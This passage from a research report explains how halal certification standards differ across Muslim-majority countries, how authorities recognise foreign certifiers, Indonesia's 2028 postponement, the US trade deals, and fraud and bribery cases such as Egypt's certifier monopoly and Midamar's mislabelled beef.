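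The standards take the stricter view. Clause 5.4 of OIC/SMIIC 1 bars gelatine and rennet (an enzyme used to make cheese) from forbidden sources, and clause 5.12 requires all enzymes to come from halal sources. Malaysia classes anything derived from pigs as the most serious kind of impurity. The Gulf's definition of a halal certificate covers gelatine and rennet, and the Saudi food regulator requires a halal slaughter certificate for raw gelatine, according to SFDA (2025).

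Pork gelatine would therefore fail almost everywhere, and in practice the standards differ on how a company proves that its gelatine or enzymes didn't come from pigs. Hulwati and colleagues write that Indonesia typically asks for halal certificates, specifications and traceability, while Malaysia may add site audits and laboratory tests. Even beef gelatine needs paperwork from the slaughterhouse to show that the cow was killed correctly.

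### Why a single standard never arrived

The first worldwide attempt at a halal standard was the *General Guidelines for Use of the Term “Halal”* (1997), from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two United Nations agencies. The guidelines acknowledge "minor differences in opinion" among Islamic schools of law and leave interpretation to the importing country. They also recommend that the importing country accept certificates from the exporting country's religious authorities in principle, unless the importing country can justify other specific requirements.

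Those two provisions conflict, because an importing country that interprets Islamic law differently can use that difference as its justification for refusing a certificate. The guidelines are only advisory, and they do not mention stunning. On other points they are specific enough to cause disagreement. For example, they call for God's name to be said immediately before each animal is slaughtered, so a plant that follows the UAE's rule of saying it once per group would not comply.

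In Europe, the obstacle was the question of who had the right to write a standard. Austria, which had a national halal document, proposed a European standard in 2009. After a feasibility study, the standards body CEN set up a Turkish-led committee, which first met in 2013 and planned to publish a voluntary standard in 2017. CEN had doubts from the start. FoodNavigator's *European halal* (2013) quotes CEN's spokeswoman on the "additional load" of the subject's religious nature.

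CEN planned to consult an advisory group of Islamic authorities on religious matters. In April 2015 the French Muslim council, two major mosques, certifiers and consumer groups met in Lyon and rejected the project. They objected that the standards bodies had invited Muslim institutions only as "technical support", and declared that no non-Muslim organisation may own a halal standard that Muslims use. They demanded that religious institutions take over the committee (HalalFocus, *French Muslim Stakeholders Release about the CEN/AFNOR Halal Standard*, 2015).

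In June 2015 a Turkish certifier and several European ones held a congress in Istanbul to oppose the CEN project. Universiti Malaysia Sabah's *Halal Meeting in Istanbul, Turkey* names machine slaughter, recorded prayers and stunning as the disputed subjects. CEN never published the standard, and Standards Norway's *SN/K 137* lists the Norwegian committee that followed the work as suspended. In 2017 the French standards body AFNOR issued its own experimental standard, and SMIIC complained that it had left out Muslim religious experts, according to ASIDCOM's *The proposed AFNOR Standard on Halal is rejected at the international level* (2017).

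The UAE proposed that ISO begin work on halal, but ISO's management board rejected the idea after a ballot that closed in January 2016, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *New ISO/IEC proposals for international standardization* (2017).

SMIIC avoids the objection about religious authority because its members are Muslim-majority states and other OIC members. But countries can choose which of its standards to adopt, if any. Hakim and Amaliyah count 44 of the OIC's 57 members as having joined SMIIC, but they write in their abstract that about 35 percent have not, which would mean only about 37 have. An Indonesian trade official told them in 2023 that Indonesian food still needed Emirati certification to enter the UAE, even though both countries belong to SMIIC.

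SMIIC has made more progress where less is at stake. PAFN's *Conditions and Requirements Guide for Importing Halal Food to State of Kuwait* lists several SMIIC standards on terminology, transport, storage and retail that became Gulf standards in 2024. SMIIC (2026) also reports 19 training programmes on its halal standards.

When members can't agree, SMIIC sometimes asks for a label instead of choosing a side. Its main food standard permits all fish but requires labels to distinguish fish without scales, which many Shia Muslims do not eat. An OIC meeting reported by HalalFocus also recommended writing national differences into the common standard so that those differences would not block it. Because Pakistan has its own annex, a certificate that names OIC/SMIIC 1 does not by itself show that a chicken meets Pakistan's version.

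### Religion, prestige or money

Some clauses clearly differ for religious reasons. Pakistan replaced the OIC's broad permission for seafood with one limited to fish, shrimps and prawns, citing the prevailing view among its jurists. Forbidding squid gives Pakistan no obvious commercial advantage, and the Hanafi school, which most Pakistani Muslims follow, has long allowed only fish among sea animals.

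However, a country's school of law does not reliably predict its rules on stunning. The Hanafi school also predominates in Turkey, where the accreditation body has certifiers check how plants stun animals rather than forbidding stunning outright. Indonesia and Malaysia share a school too, but Nisa notes that these neighbours have different slaughter requirements. Scholars within one school can sincerely disagree, so this does not show that anyone's religious reasons are a pretext, but something besides the school must determine which opinion becomes law.

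Pakistan bans stunning partly because of how its meat industry already works. PSQCA says the country's whole industry "is designed on non-stunning structure". Local plants can carry on as before, while a foreign plant that stuns has to change its line or give up the Pakistani market. The rule therefore protects home producers, whether or not that was the intent.

National prestige shows more in contests to lead the standards bodies than in the clauses of the standards. When the UAE won the chair of SMIIC's halal food committee, its environment minister called the win a "new distinguished international achievement", according to HalalFocus. HalalFocus also reported that the Emirati delegation promoted the UAE's own national halal mark at SMIIC's 2018 general assembly. Prestige may help explain why governments with similar rules each want their own standard and logo, but it does not explain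 differences in the rules, such as one government's ban on stunning.

Income from certification could have a similar effect, since every country that insists on its own certificate creates work for the certifiers it approves. The French statement of 2015 said all halal auditing and certification should be left to Muslim operators under recognised religious authorities, and its signatories included certifiers such as AVS. These certifiers had money at stake, but so did rivals who might have used a CEN standard to compete with them. The signatories' religious objection also has merit, because CEN would have let Islamic authorities advise on a religious standard but not make the final decision.

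Hakim and Amaliyah name both market protection and differences between schools of law as obstacles to a common standard. They rely mainly on interviews with officials in Indonesia, an exporter that wants easier access to other markets, so their evidence tells us more about how the barriers look to Indonesia than about why importing governments keep them. The UAE requires its own certificate from Indonesia, a fellow SMIIC member, even for foods on which the two countries' rules agree, which is hard to explain by religious difference alone. Market protection is one possible reason, but the UAE could also doubt the quality of Indonesian audits, and a common standard would not remove that doubt.

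## How do halal authorities decide which foreign certificates to accept?

Halal authorities usually pick foreign certifiers they trust and accept the certificates those certifiers issue. The authority approves each certifier by name for certain kinds of product, and the certifier has to apply the authority's standard. Chicken certified by anyone else normally doesn't count as halal in that market, however carefully the plant slaughtered it. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act follows a similar model.

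Indonesia calls its approvals mutual recognition agreements, but they are less reciprocal than the name suggests. The other party is often a private Islamic organisation. A certifier in Brisbane, for example, can agree to apply Indonesia's rules, but it has nothing equivalent to offer in return because Australia doesn't require imported food to be halal. Recognition can be mutual only between countries that both control halal imports, such as Indonesia and Malaysia.

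### Lists of approved certifiers

Malaysia lets importers sell most foods without a halal certificate. But under a 2011 order on trade descriptions, they can call a food halal only if Jakim (the federal religious department) or a foreign certifier that Jakim recognises has certified it. Beef, lamb and poultry must be halal to enter the country.

Jakim's published list of recognised foreign certifiers has in recent years included more than 80 bodies in over 40 countries. Certifiers apply by submitting documents, and Jakim audits them. To stay on the list, they must keep meeting Malaysia's requirements on Islamic law, hygiene, safety and auditing, as the religious affairs minister stressed in Bernama's *All Foreign Halal Certification Bodies Subject To Malaysia’s Standards* (2025).

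Indonesia's list is longer. By September 2026 its state halal agency, BPJPH, had signed agreements with 116 of the 199 foreign bodies that had applied, according to Antara News' *Indonesia assures imports continuity ahead of October's halal mandate* (2026). It is unclear how many of the other 83 had failed and how many were still waiting. Antara News also gave an earlier count of 102 bodies in about 38 countries, from around the time of Indonesia's trade deal with the United States, and reported that each agreement lasts two to four years, with periodic supervision.

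RRI's *Indonesia Ensures Halal Protection in Trade Pact with United States* names the five American bodies that Indonesia has approved: IFANCA, AHF, ISA, HTO and ISWA. IFANCA is also on Malaysia's list, but it had to get each approval separately, much as the British certifier BSI obtained three accreditations for the same AI standard.

### The Gulf and SMIIC routes

The Gulf states add an accreditation body between the importing authority and the certifier. Part 2 of their shared standard (GSO 2055-2) sets requirements for halal certifiers, and part 3 (GSO 2055-3) sets requirements for the bodies that accredit them. A Brazilian certifier that wants its certificates to count in the United Arab Emirates first obtains accreditation from a body the UAE accepts, such as the Gulf states' joint accreditation centre. It then registers with the UAE's industry ministry, which doesn't list certifiers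 on the basis of accreditation alone.

SMIIC has a parallel pair of standards, OIC/SMIIC 2 for certifiers and OIC/SMIIC 3 for accreditation bodies. Turkey's accreditation body, HAK, uses them to examine certifiers at home and abroad.

Relying on an accreditation body spares the importing authority from auditing every foreign certifier itself. This works only if the authority trusts the accreditation body, and accreditation bodies work from two families of standards. A certifier that sells to both Turkey and the Gulf may need to satisfy both. The International Halal Accreditation Forum, founded in Dubai in 2016, tries to reduce the duplication by having halal accreditation bodies evaluate one another. As with the worldwide accreditation arrangement, governments don't have to follow its results.

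### An Australian cheese in Indonesia

A Melbourne company that wants to sell cheese as halal in Jakarta can follow the Indonesian procedure set out in *Complying with Indonesian halal requirements*, by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The procedure is voluntary now but will be mandatory for most food exporters from 18 October 2028.

1. The company checks whether the cheese needs a certificate. Indonesia exempts a "positive list" of mostly raw materials, such as unprocessed nuts and cereals. Cheese is a processed food, and its rennet may come from a calf's stomach, so it is unlikely to qualify.
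2. The company chooses a certifier that BPJPH has approved for food. Australia has 14, and a Melbourne company can use one in Perth. The choice is narrower for some other products. Twelve of the 14 may certify slaughtering, but only one may certify cosmetics.
3. The certifier audits the company and issues a halal certificate. The company has to keep the cheese apart from non-halal products throughout production, storage and transport, which includes using separate tools and machinery.
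4. The Indonesian importer, or an official representative in Indonesia, registers the certificate on BPJPH's online portal, SiHalal. The fee is 800,000 rupiah, or about 65 Australian dollars, per certificate.
5. BPJPH issues a registration number, and the importer downloads a label with the agency's logo and that number. The Australian certifier may add its own logo. BPJPH prefers the label in purple but accepts black and white if purple isn't technically possible.
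6. The importer can reuse the number for later shipments of the same type of product under the same certificate.

If the company takes on a second Indonesian importer, that importer must register the same certificate again and gets a different registration number. If three importers each registered all five of a company's certificates, the 15 registrations would cost 12 million rupiah, or nearly 1,000 Australian dollars, at the current fee.

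For most exporters the packaging is probably a bigger nuisance than the fee. A wrapper printed in Melbourne with one importer's number would be wrong for cheese sold through a different importer. Indonesian officials have said that importers may stick the labels on in their own warehouses, which would solve this, but Australia is asking for written confirmation because the assurance was only verbal. The system helps BPJPH because each number identifies a company in Indonesia that the agency can question if something goes wrong.

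The cheese maker could also apply to BPJPH directly. DFAT understands that such a certificate doesn't expire as long as the ingredients and process stay the same, though Indonesian auditors carry out a monitoring assessment every four years. The company would have to pay for the auditors' flights, hotels and daily allowances, and might wait a while for a visit. For a small exporter, an approved certifier in its own city is likely to be much cheaper.

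Indonesia requires a company seeking certification to have a Muslim "halal supervisor" who coordinates its halal processes, which is harder to meet by paying a fee than other requirements are. Indonesia recently wrote to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, that it would not enforce the religious condition in countries where Muslims are a minority, provided the supervisor is certified by a training institution recommended by BPJPH, Indonesia's halal agency. It has not yet put this exemption into its regulations.

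Indonesia still allows imports of pork and alcohol without a halal certificate, but they need a conspicuous non-halal label. Sellers must therefore declare whether a product is halal.

### Indonesia's 2026 postponement

Indonesia passed its halal law in 2014 and is phasing it in over 15 years. Imported food was due to come under the law in October 2024, but the government postponed this to October 2026, as Beef Central's *New Halal requirements coming for Indonesian beef market* (2026) recounts. Indonesia's own micro and small businesses also had until October 2026, but its larger food companies still had to comply in 2024.

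On 10 August 2026 BPJPH added another step with Decision No. 4/2026, which ordered inspections of goods abroad before they left for Indonesia. According to *Indonesia tightens controls on halal products imported from abroad*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade, the importer would have applied online and chosen an inspection body designated by BPJPH. Inspectors would have gone to the loading warehouse, compared the goods with their documents, and reported to BPJPH whether the goods complied, all before the importer submitted a customs declaration. Pork and alcohol, which need no halal certificate, would have needed the inspection too.

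The rule requiring inspection before shipment had a reasonable aim, since a certifier audits a factory from time to time and its certificate can't show that the boxes in a particular container came from the approved production line. But the inspection also removes much of the benefit of recognising the certifier, because the exporter has to prove the product's status again. Vietnam's trade office in Jakarta expected higher costs and delays, particularly at first, because product codes, invoices, packing lists, production dates and labels would all have to match. Australia also raised concerns with Indonesia.

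BPJPH insisted the rule was not a trade barrier, according to Republika's *BPJPH Tegaskan Regulasi Produk Halal Impor Bukan Hambatan Perdagangan* (2026). On 17 September the trade minister, Budi Santoso, made a similar point about halal certification as a whole, saying that imported goods could still enter but needed a certificate once they were on sale.

By then businesses were lobbying for more time, as Juwita reported in *Businesses ‘not ready’ as halal deadline nears, push delays* (2026). MUI, the council of religious scholars, opposed an extension. It had warned on 2 September that another delay would be unjust and would show that the government wasn't serious about serving the public (Republika, *MUI*, 2026).

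On 10 October the head of BPJPH, Ahmad Haikal Hasan, still said "There will be no delays" in Antara News' *Indonesia rules out delay in mandatory halal certification policy* (2026). But he mentioned that the government was drafting special treatment for small businesses and some imports.

Six days later the government announced a delay. Government Regulation No. 40 of 2026 moved the deadline for imported food, drink and slaughtered products to 18 October 2028, and gave small domestic businesses until 17 October 2028. It also extended the deadlines for cosmetics, health supplements, chemicals and certain consumer goods by two years. The deadlines for medicines remained 2029 for over-the-counter medicines and 2034 for most prescription drugs. The regulation also revoked the inspection rule, which had been due to take effect about five weeks earlier.

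MUI objected at once. Its deputy chairman, Cholil Nafis, asked how the government dared to postpone what a law had already decided, and the council urged Muslims to avoid products without a halal label (Republika's *MUI Sesalkan Wajib Halal Ditunda hingga 2028, Ini Imbauan untuk Umat* (2026)). CNN Indonesia's *MUI Tak Setuju Wajib Halal Ditunda, Ini Alasannya* (2026) also reported the council's objection three days later.

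Officials have given several reasons for the change:

- The coordinating ministry for economic affairs cited the "readiness of the halal ecosystem" and, for imports, the need to complete recognition agreements, in Antara News' *RI extends halal certification mandate for select sectors to Oct. 2028* (2026).
- The government also said it had acted on input from various associations, according to Khalisha (2026), in *Government extends some halal certification deadlines to 2028*.
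- Haikal said that President Prabowo Subianto had weighed many considerations and that many businesses weren't ready, some because of their raw materials. BPJPH itself was "100 percent" ready, he told Metro TV's *Sertifikasi Halal UMKM Ditunda, Kepala BPJPH* (2026).
- The coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, told ambassadors in November that most embassies had raised halal policy, and that the extension should prevent trade problems. His remarks are in Antara News' *Indonesian govt extends halal certification deadline to October 2028* (2026).

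These explanations could both be true, but each speaker had a reason to choose his own. The head of an agency that had just promised no delay would naturally blame unprepared businesses, and a minister at a breakfast with diplomats would mention their concerns. Foreign pressure probably mattered, since the government withdrew an inspection rule that applied only to imports. But foreign pressure doesn't easily explain why Indonesia's own small businesses got the same two years, so domestic lobbying probably mattered too. Nobody has published evidence showing which mattered more, or what changed between 10 and 16 October.

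The number of approved certifiers suggests the shortage was real. A month before the deadline, BPJPH had not yet approved 42 percent of its foreign applicants. An exporter whose usual certifier was still unapproved would have had to find another or pay for Indonesian auditors to visit. The EU had delayed its rules for high-risk AI three months earlier for much the same reason.

The postponement also means that a foreign company can export biscuits to Indonesia without halal certification until 2028, while a large Indonesian company that makes similar biscuits must already have it.

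### Malaysia's trade deal with the United States

Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025. In the joint statement that Malaysia's trade ministry published with the text (MITI), Malaysia committed to "streamlining halal requirements" for cosmetics, medicines and medical devices, and to simplifying halal and facility registration requirements for American food.

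The US Trade Representative's fact sheet listed streamlined halal certification among Malaysia's concessions, according to CodeBlue's *Trade Deal Compels Malaysia To Accept US Food Safety, Agricultural Standards* (2025). Over the next ten days, however, Malaysian ministers said that little had changed. The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told Bernama (2025) that American products would still have to meet Malaysia's halal standards and be certified by a body that Jakim recognises.

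The religious affairs minister, Mohd Na'im Mokhtar, told parliament that Article 2.5 merely allows the logos of certifiers that Jakim recognises, to simplify paperwork (The Star's *No compromise on halal standards, final verification still under Jakim control* (2025)). He was evidently referring to an annex, because Article 2.5 of the main agreement covers the names of cheeses and meats.

Both accounts can be true, because a country can shorten the forms and speed up approvals without changing what counts as halal. Jakim also already recognized American certifiers before the deal.

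Article 2.2 of the main text is less reassuring for Jakim. As reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*, it requires Malaysia to admit American goods that comply with US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Halal certification is a form of conformity assessment, so a lawyer could argue that Malaysia can't require it for these goods. The argument looks weak, because the parties negotiated separate terms for halal and specific clauses normally prevail over general ones. But the government could have avoided the question by excluding religious requirements from Article 2.2.

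### Indonesia's deal with the United States

Indonesia went much further in the agreement that Presidents Prabowo and Trump signed in Washington on 19 February 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as giving Americans "unprecedented market access". WTI's *Indonesia* (2026) reproduces the main text and Annex III. The main text has the same general clause on conformity assessment as Malaysia's agreement, and Annex III covers halal in Article 2.9 for manufactured goods and Article 2.22 for food and farm products.

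| Subject | Indonesia's general rule | What the annex requires for American goods |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics, medical devices and other manufactured goods | Halal certificate and label for many of them, in stages from 2028 | No halal certificate or label |
| Food without animal ingredients | Certificate, unless on the positive list | No halal certificate or label |
| Slaughter | Indonesia's own halal requirements | Indonesia accepts practices that comply with Islamic law or with the standards of any SMIIC member |
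| Approved certifiers | Each may certify only the products in its scope | Any recognised US certifier may certify any product |
| Non-halal products | Must carry a non-halal label | No such label, though Indonesia may require ingredient lists |
| Halal supervisor | Required, and by regulation a Muslim | Indonesia may not require companies to appoint a halal expert |

The clause on slaughter comes close to recognising every SMIIC member's requirements as equivalent, although the members disagree about slaughter. An American plant could apparently use a mechanical blade under the Emirati standard and sell the chicken in Indonesia, where MUI prefers slaughter by hand. American exporters, unlike Indonesian producers, could thus choose whichever member's standard suited them best.

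Meat still needs a halal certificate under the annex. Indonesia must accept the slaughter practices, but BPJPH still decides which American certifiers to recognise and must make those decisions faster.

In Indonesia, MUI's Asrorun Ni'am Sholeh said that Muslims could not consume a product that wasn't halal, even if it was free, and urged them to avoid American products that didn't comply. According to Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2026), he was willing to simplify the administration and reduce costs and waiting times, but not to compromise on the substance. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that critics saw the provisions as encroaching on Indonesia's halal standards, and in March it published an analysis of how the deal might weaken certification (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

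Nanung Danar Dono, a halal researcher at Gadjah Mada University, connected the debate to differences between the schools of Islamic law followed in Indonesia (UGM). That fits the slaughter clause well but the cosmetics exemption less well, since no school makes a product's halal status depend on whether it comes from America.

Indonesia's cabinet secretary, Teddy Indra Wijaya, denied reports that American goods would be exempt from halal certification (The Star, *Indonesia clarifies that halal certification applies to US products*, 2026). He said that products the law requires to be halal would still need a label from an American or Indonesian halal body, and that certification remained mandatory for food and drink.

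His statement is right about meat but hard to reconcile with the rest of the annex, which says that Indonesia "shall exempt" American manufactured goods and non-animal products. It could be technically correct if Indonesia first changed its law to stop requiring the exempt products to be halal, but that would do little to reassure a shopper who cares whether a lipstick contains pig fat.

The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements have been signed, but neither appears to be in force. The Malaysian agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, and the Indonesian one after 90 days, unless they agree on another date. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of these notifications. Either party can withdraw from the Malaysian agreement with 180 days' notice, and from the Indonesian one with 30.

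Indonesia's postponement gives American cosmetics and packaged foods the same two extra years as everyone else's, so the exemptions would matter mainly from October 2028. The US deal also obliges Indonesia to reform its pre-shipment inspections to address American exporters' concerns. But the parties signed the deal six months before BPJPH issued its halal inspection rule, so that clause must have referred to older inspections, and no official has publicly cited the clause as a reason for revoking the rule.

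Australia and the United States asked Indonesia for some of the same concessions and got them in different forms. Indonesia told Australia in a letter that it would relax the condition on the halal supervisor's religion, and promised the United States in a treaty that it would not require a halal expert at all. The treaty would be harder than the letter for a later Indonesian government to reverse quietly, but the concession to Australia changes Indonesia's system less because it keeps the supervisor.

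### Brazil's chicken case at the WTO

Brazil, one of the world's largest exporters of halal chicken, took Indonesia to the WTO in 2014 for keeping out Brazilian chicken. In October 2017, the panel (DS484) ruled against several of Indonesia's import rules, including a list of permitted products that left out chicken cut into pieces.

A WTO panel rejected Brazil's complaint that Indonesia enforced its halal labelling rules more strictly on imported chicken than on domestic chicken, which traders often sell fresh in markets. The panel found that Brazil had not proved a breach of the WTO's rule against treating imports worse than domestic goods. Brazil did not dispute that Indonesia could require chicken to be halal.

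The panel did not decide whether a country may refuse a halal certificate from a competent foreign certifier, or whether a particular halal requirement is stricter than necessary. A country with better evidence of unequal enforcement could still win a similar case.

Winning a WTO case would not necessarily open the market. In 2020 Indonesia appealed a follow-up ruling on whether it had complied, but the WTO's Appellate Body had no members left to hear the appeal. The United States later negotiated part of the access Brazil had sought through the WTO, in a 2026 deal that requires Indonesia to admit American chicken parts.

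The American exemptions could lead to a WTO dispute. The WTO's most-favoured-nation rule normally requires a member that gives an advantage to one country's products to give it to similar products from other members. If Indonesia let American face cream in without a halal certificate, Australia or South Korea could ask for the same treatment. Indonesia might invoke the exception for measures that protect public morals, but it would then have to explain why protecting them requires a certificate for Australian face cream and not for American.

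### Whether recognition increased trade or cut costs

There is little good evidence that halal recognition agreements have increased trade. Australia had sold Indonesia almost 20,000 tonnes of boxed beef in 2026 by early October, according to Beef Central. This shows that exporters can sell beef under halal requirements, but not that recognition caused the sales, because price, drought, exchange rates and Indonesian import permits also affect how much beef Australia sells.

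A better test would follow countries whose certifiers gained BPJPH's approval at different times, and compare their exports of certified products with those of countries still waiting. Even that would be difficult now, because Indonesia does not yet require certificates for most imported food, so an approval may have made little difference to whether a company could export. The comparison should be more useful after October 2028, if the requirement takes effect then.

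The evidence on costs is somewhat better, though it comes from the fee structure, not measurements. An exporter that uses an approved local certifier saves money compared with applying to BPJPH directly. It doesn't pay for Indonesian auditors to travel, and it can use one certificate with several importers, at about 65 Australian dollars per registration.

A halal requirement raises the same exporter's costs, because it has to pay for an audit, separate its production lines and change its labels. Approval of a local certifier only limits the increase. The extra work may be modest for a company that already sold halal food to Muslim customers, but one that had never needed a certificate might leave the Indonesian market, or put a non-halal label on its product and lose customers.

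The savings from recognition are also easy to undo. Under BPJPH's inspection rule, exporters would have had to arrange and probably pay for a check before each shipment, even though every recognition agreement would have stayed in place. Counting agreements would therefore have missed the lost savings.

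## How have halal certificates failed, and who found out?

The recognition procedures described above work only if the authority chooses its certifiers on merit and the goods match their papers. Both conditions have sometimes failed. One government gave a monopoly to a certifier with no known experience, an exporter falsified the origin of its beef, smugglers allegedly printed their own halal marks, and laboratories found traces of pig in certified sweets.

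| Case | What failed | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, from 2019 | The government's choice of certifier | US agriculture officials and displaced certifiers; later the FBI and prosecutors | Weeks for the first objections, five years for the convictions |
| Midamar, United States | The papers and labels on exported beef | US federal authorities | About five years from the last false labels to the first conviction |
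| Malaysia, 2020 | Border controls and the halal mark | Officials who raided a warehouse, and a newspaper | Unknown; the newspaper alleged 40 years |
| Indonesia, 2025 | The match between certified products and their contents | Government laboratories | Unknown |

### Egypt's single certifier

Four American certifiers could issue halal certificates for meat going to Egypt until spring 2019, when Egypt's agriculture ministry removed them all after an audit. The ministry told exporters to use IS EG Halal, a company in New Jersey. The trade journalist Max Green quoted the Cairo office of the US Department of Agriculture as saying it knew of no earlier halal work by the company and no ties between it and American Islamic organisations. The office counted seven certifiers that Egypt had suspended or rejected without explanation, which may be why Al Manassa's *Egypt exempts imported dairy from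 halal certification* (2025) says the company replaced seven firms rather than four.

Certification fees rose steeply. According to the farm-trade publication Agri-Pulse, USDA put the old price at $10 to $20 per metric ton and the new one at $333 per ton for a 15-ton shipment. The price of certifying that shipment would have risen from $150–$300 to about $5,000, or 17 to 33 times as much. USDA also more cautiously described the increase as "over tenfold in some cases". Habib Ghanim, who owns one of the displaced certifiers, said he had charged a fifth of IS EG's price. He wanted his business back, but USDA, which had no such interest, found an even larger increase.

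Exporters mostly paid, since the United States produces far more liver than Americans eat and Egyptian buyers pay much better than pet-food makers. American sales of beef offal to Egypt, mainly liver, grew from $69 million in 2021 to $90 million in 2022, so export figures alone would not have revealed a problem.

Egypt soon extended the monopoly to other countries, including Brazil, where it applied to beef from 1 October 2019. Enterprise's *Brazilian beef exporters pressuring Egypt to take back halal meat certificate decision* (2019) reported that the exporters had asked their embassy to fight it. By 2022 IS EG was certifying all the poultry Brazil sold to Egypt, worth $88 million.

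USDA and the American embassy had asked Egypt to reconsider in April and May 2019. On 23 May Robert Menendez, a US senator from New Jersey, called USDA's undersecretary for trade and insisted that the department stop opposing the monopoly. The undersecretary did not give in, but IS EG kept the monopoly. This account is from the prosecutors' statement in IRS's *Former U.S. Senator Robert Menendez sentenced to 11 years in prison* (2025), which draws on the indictment, trial evidence and public filings.

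Prosecutors said that IS EG had no revenue before Egypt granted it the monopoly, and that its operator, Wael Hana, used the proceeds to pay bribes. The company paid about $23,000 towards the mortgage of Nadine Arslanian, who later married Menendez, and wrote three $10,000 cheques to a consulting company that Menendez had helped her create. When the FBI searched the couple's home in June 2022, it found more than $480,000 in cash and gold bars worth over $100,000.

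In July 2024 a jury convicted Menendez, Hana and the property developer Fred Daibes, who had backed IS EG, of bribery, foreign-agent and obstruction offences. The judge sentenced Menendez to 11 years in prison and Daibes to seven. Hana got just over eight years and a $1.25 million fine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Senator Menendez Gets 11 Years for Gold Bar Bribe Scheme*. A second jury convicted Nadine Menendez in April 2025, and she was sentenced to 54 months in prison (IRS's *Nadine Menendez sentenced to 54 months in prison* (2025)).

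The American juries did not have to decide why Egyptian officials chose IS EG or whether any of them broke Egyptian law. Prosecutors also did not have to show that IS EG had certified meat that was not halal, and there appears to be no public finding that it did. Its inspectors may have done adequate work, but Egyptian shoppers had little reason to rely on that, because the company had not earned its position through a record of sound inspections.

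USDA noticed IS EG's lack of experience within weeks and documented the higher fees within three months. Early detection made no difference because Egypt alone decided which certificates to accept, and exporters who distrusted IS EG had no other certifier for shipments there.

### What Egypt has changed since

In December 2023, less than three months after American prosecutors charged Menendez and Hana, Egypt's veterinary service issued a decision that lets other halal certifiers register. In a notice circulated by the WTO (2024), Egypt said one aim was to make trade easier by recognising internationally accredited certifiers. The Dutch embassy's agricultural team wrote in Agroberichten Buitenland's *Egypt postponement of halal regulations until December 31 2024* (2023) that the decision was meant to break IS EG's monopoly, but that the conditions for registering might not be easy for every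 certifier to meet.

Dairy exporters got a clearer result in March 2025, when Egypt excluded dairy from its halal certification requirements in an addendum to the WTO's *Requirements for the importation of meat, poultry and their products* (2025). Egypt had announced in 2021 that all imported food, including dairy, would need an IS EG certificate, and then postponed the rule several times. British officials had lobbied for the exclusion, according to the UK government's *UK dairy exports to Egypt excluded from halal certification requirements* (2025), which dates the first report of the problem to May 2022. Enterprise reported that the officials estimated the rule would have added more than £1,000 in fees to each shipment.

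Much less seems to have changed for meat. In May 2025, about 17 months after the decree, Egyptian ministers were still promising to open registration to new companies and to study lower fees. USDA's *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (2025) confirms that meat and poultry still needed a halal certificate in December 2025.

IS EG then changed its name to "Halal – ALQAHIRAH" under an Egyptian addendum summarised in Freyr Solutions' *Egypt recognizes Halal AlQahirah as approved halal certification body*. From 1 February 2026, the addendum requires imported meat and poultry to have the company's certificate. In Gulfood's trade-fair listing, *Halal-AlQahirah*, the company says that Egypt's national accreditation council has accredited it. Accreditation would be an improvement on having no known experience, although the accreditor belongs to the same state that granted the monopoly.

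India is also trying to control who certifies its meat exports to Egypt, and plans to require certificates from bodies accredited under its own halal scheme. In November 2026 it delayed the rule for Egypt by another three months, to February 2027, because, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026), the recognition and registration of Egypt's certification agencies was incomplete. It is unclear whether any rival certifier has registered in Egypt under the 2023 decision.

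### Midamar's false plant numbers

Malaysia and Indonesia approve individual foreign slaughterhouses as well as certifiers. Midamar, a halal food company in Iowa, bought meat from a plant that neither country had approved. Between 2007 and 2010, Midamar's founder, Bill Aossey, had employees replace that plant's number on packages of meat with the number of an approved plant.

In July 2015 a jury found Aossey guilty on 15 counts of conspiracy, wire fraud and making false statements on export certificates, according to Perkins Coie's *Midamar Corporation Executives Plead Guilty After Founder Convicted*. His sons Jalel and Yahya, both Midamar executives, entered plea agreements shortly before their own trial. Midamar and its halal certification arm, Islamic Services of America (ISA), each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, and the court ordered the defendants to forfeit $600,000.

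These convictions establish that the labels named the wrong slaughterhouse, but not that anyone slaughtered the animals incorrectly. The false labels alone matter to an importing authority, because it had inspected one plant and was getting meat from another.

The certifier was also part of the seller's business, so it was not an independent third party. ISA is still among the five American certifiers that Indonesia approves today. A certifier can reform in ten years, and Indonesia may have examined this one closely, but a shopper in Jakarta cannot learn about the conviction from the approved label.

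American authorities were able to bring the case, although the buyers were in Asia, because the plant number appears on a federal export certificate and lying on that certificate is a federal crime. Federal inspectors have much less to do with the religious part of a halal claim. A 2014 manual barred them from interfering with ritual slaughter in any way (Aziz, 2023, *Where Do We Go From Here?*). If Midamar had used an approved plant that ignored the halal rules, the same inspectors might never have had grounds to act.

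Aziz proposes letting the USDA examine and report on ritual slaughter, with a commission to write a "gold standard" for it. The commission would face the same problem that stopped the European halal standard, which was deciding who has the right to write one. It would also have to comply with the US Constitution's ban on establishing a religion.

### Forged marks in Malaysia

In December 2020 Malaysian officials raided a warehouse in Senai, in the state of Johor, and seized about 1,500 tonnes of frozen meat worth about 30 million ringgit. They suspected the operators of putting false halal marks on imported meat. Later that month the New Straits Times, a national newspaper, reported that a cartel had been doing this for about 40 years. According to its unnamed sources, the cartel bought cheap meat from uncertified slaughterhouses abroad, sometimes mixed in horse and kangaroo, and bribed officials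 at several agencies to let the meat through.

The raid and seizure are well documented. The cartel's 40-year duration, the bribery and the horse meat were allegations, and it is unclear whether any court has tested them. If the cartel did operate for 40 years, it escaped customs, veterinary inspectors and the religious authorities all that time.

This kind of fraud works even when certifiers make no mistakes. The smuggler prints the mark without applying for it, so stricter audits of foreign certifiers would not help and could even make smuggling more profitable by raising the price of genuine halal meat.

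A number that officials can look up is a better defence, because they can compare the certified plant, product and quantity with what is in the container. Indonesia's import labels have such a number, but it identifies the importer and the certificate, not the shipment. Indonesia also planned inspections before shipment, which would have come closer to checking individual shipments, but revoked them in 2026. Neither measure helps much if the officials doing the checks take bribes.

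Laboratory tests can detect only some certificate failures. A DNA test can reveal horse meat sold as beef, but it can't show whether beef came from an approved slaughterhouse, because the DNA is the same either way.

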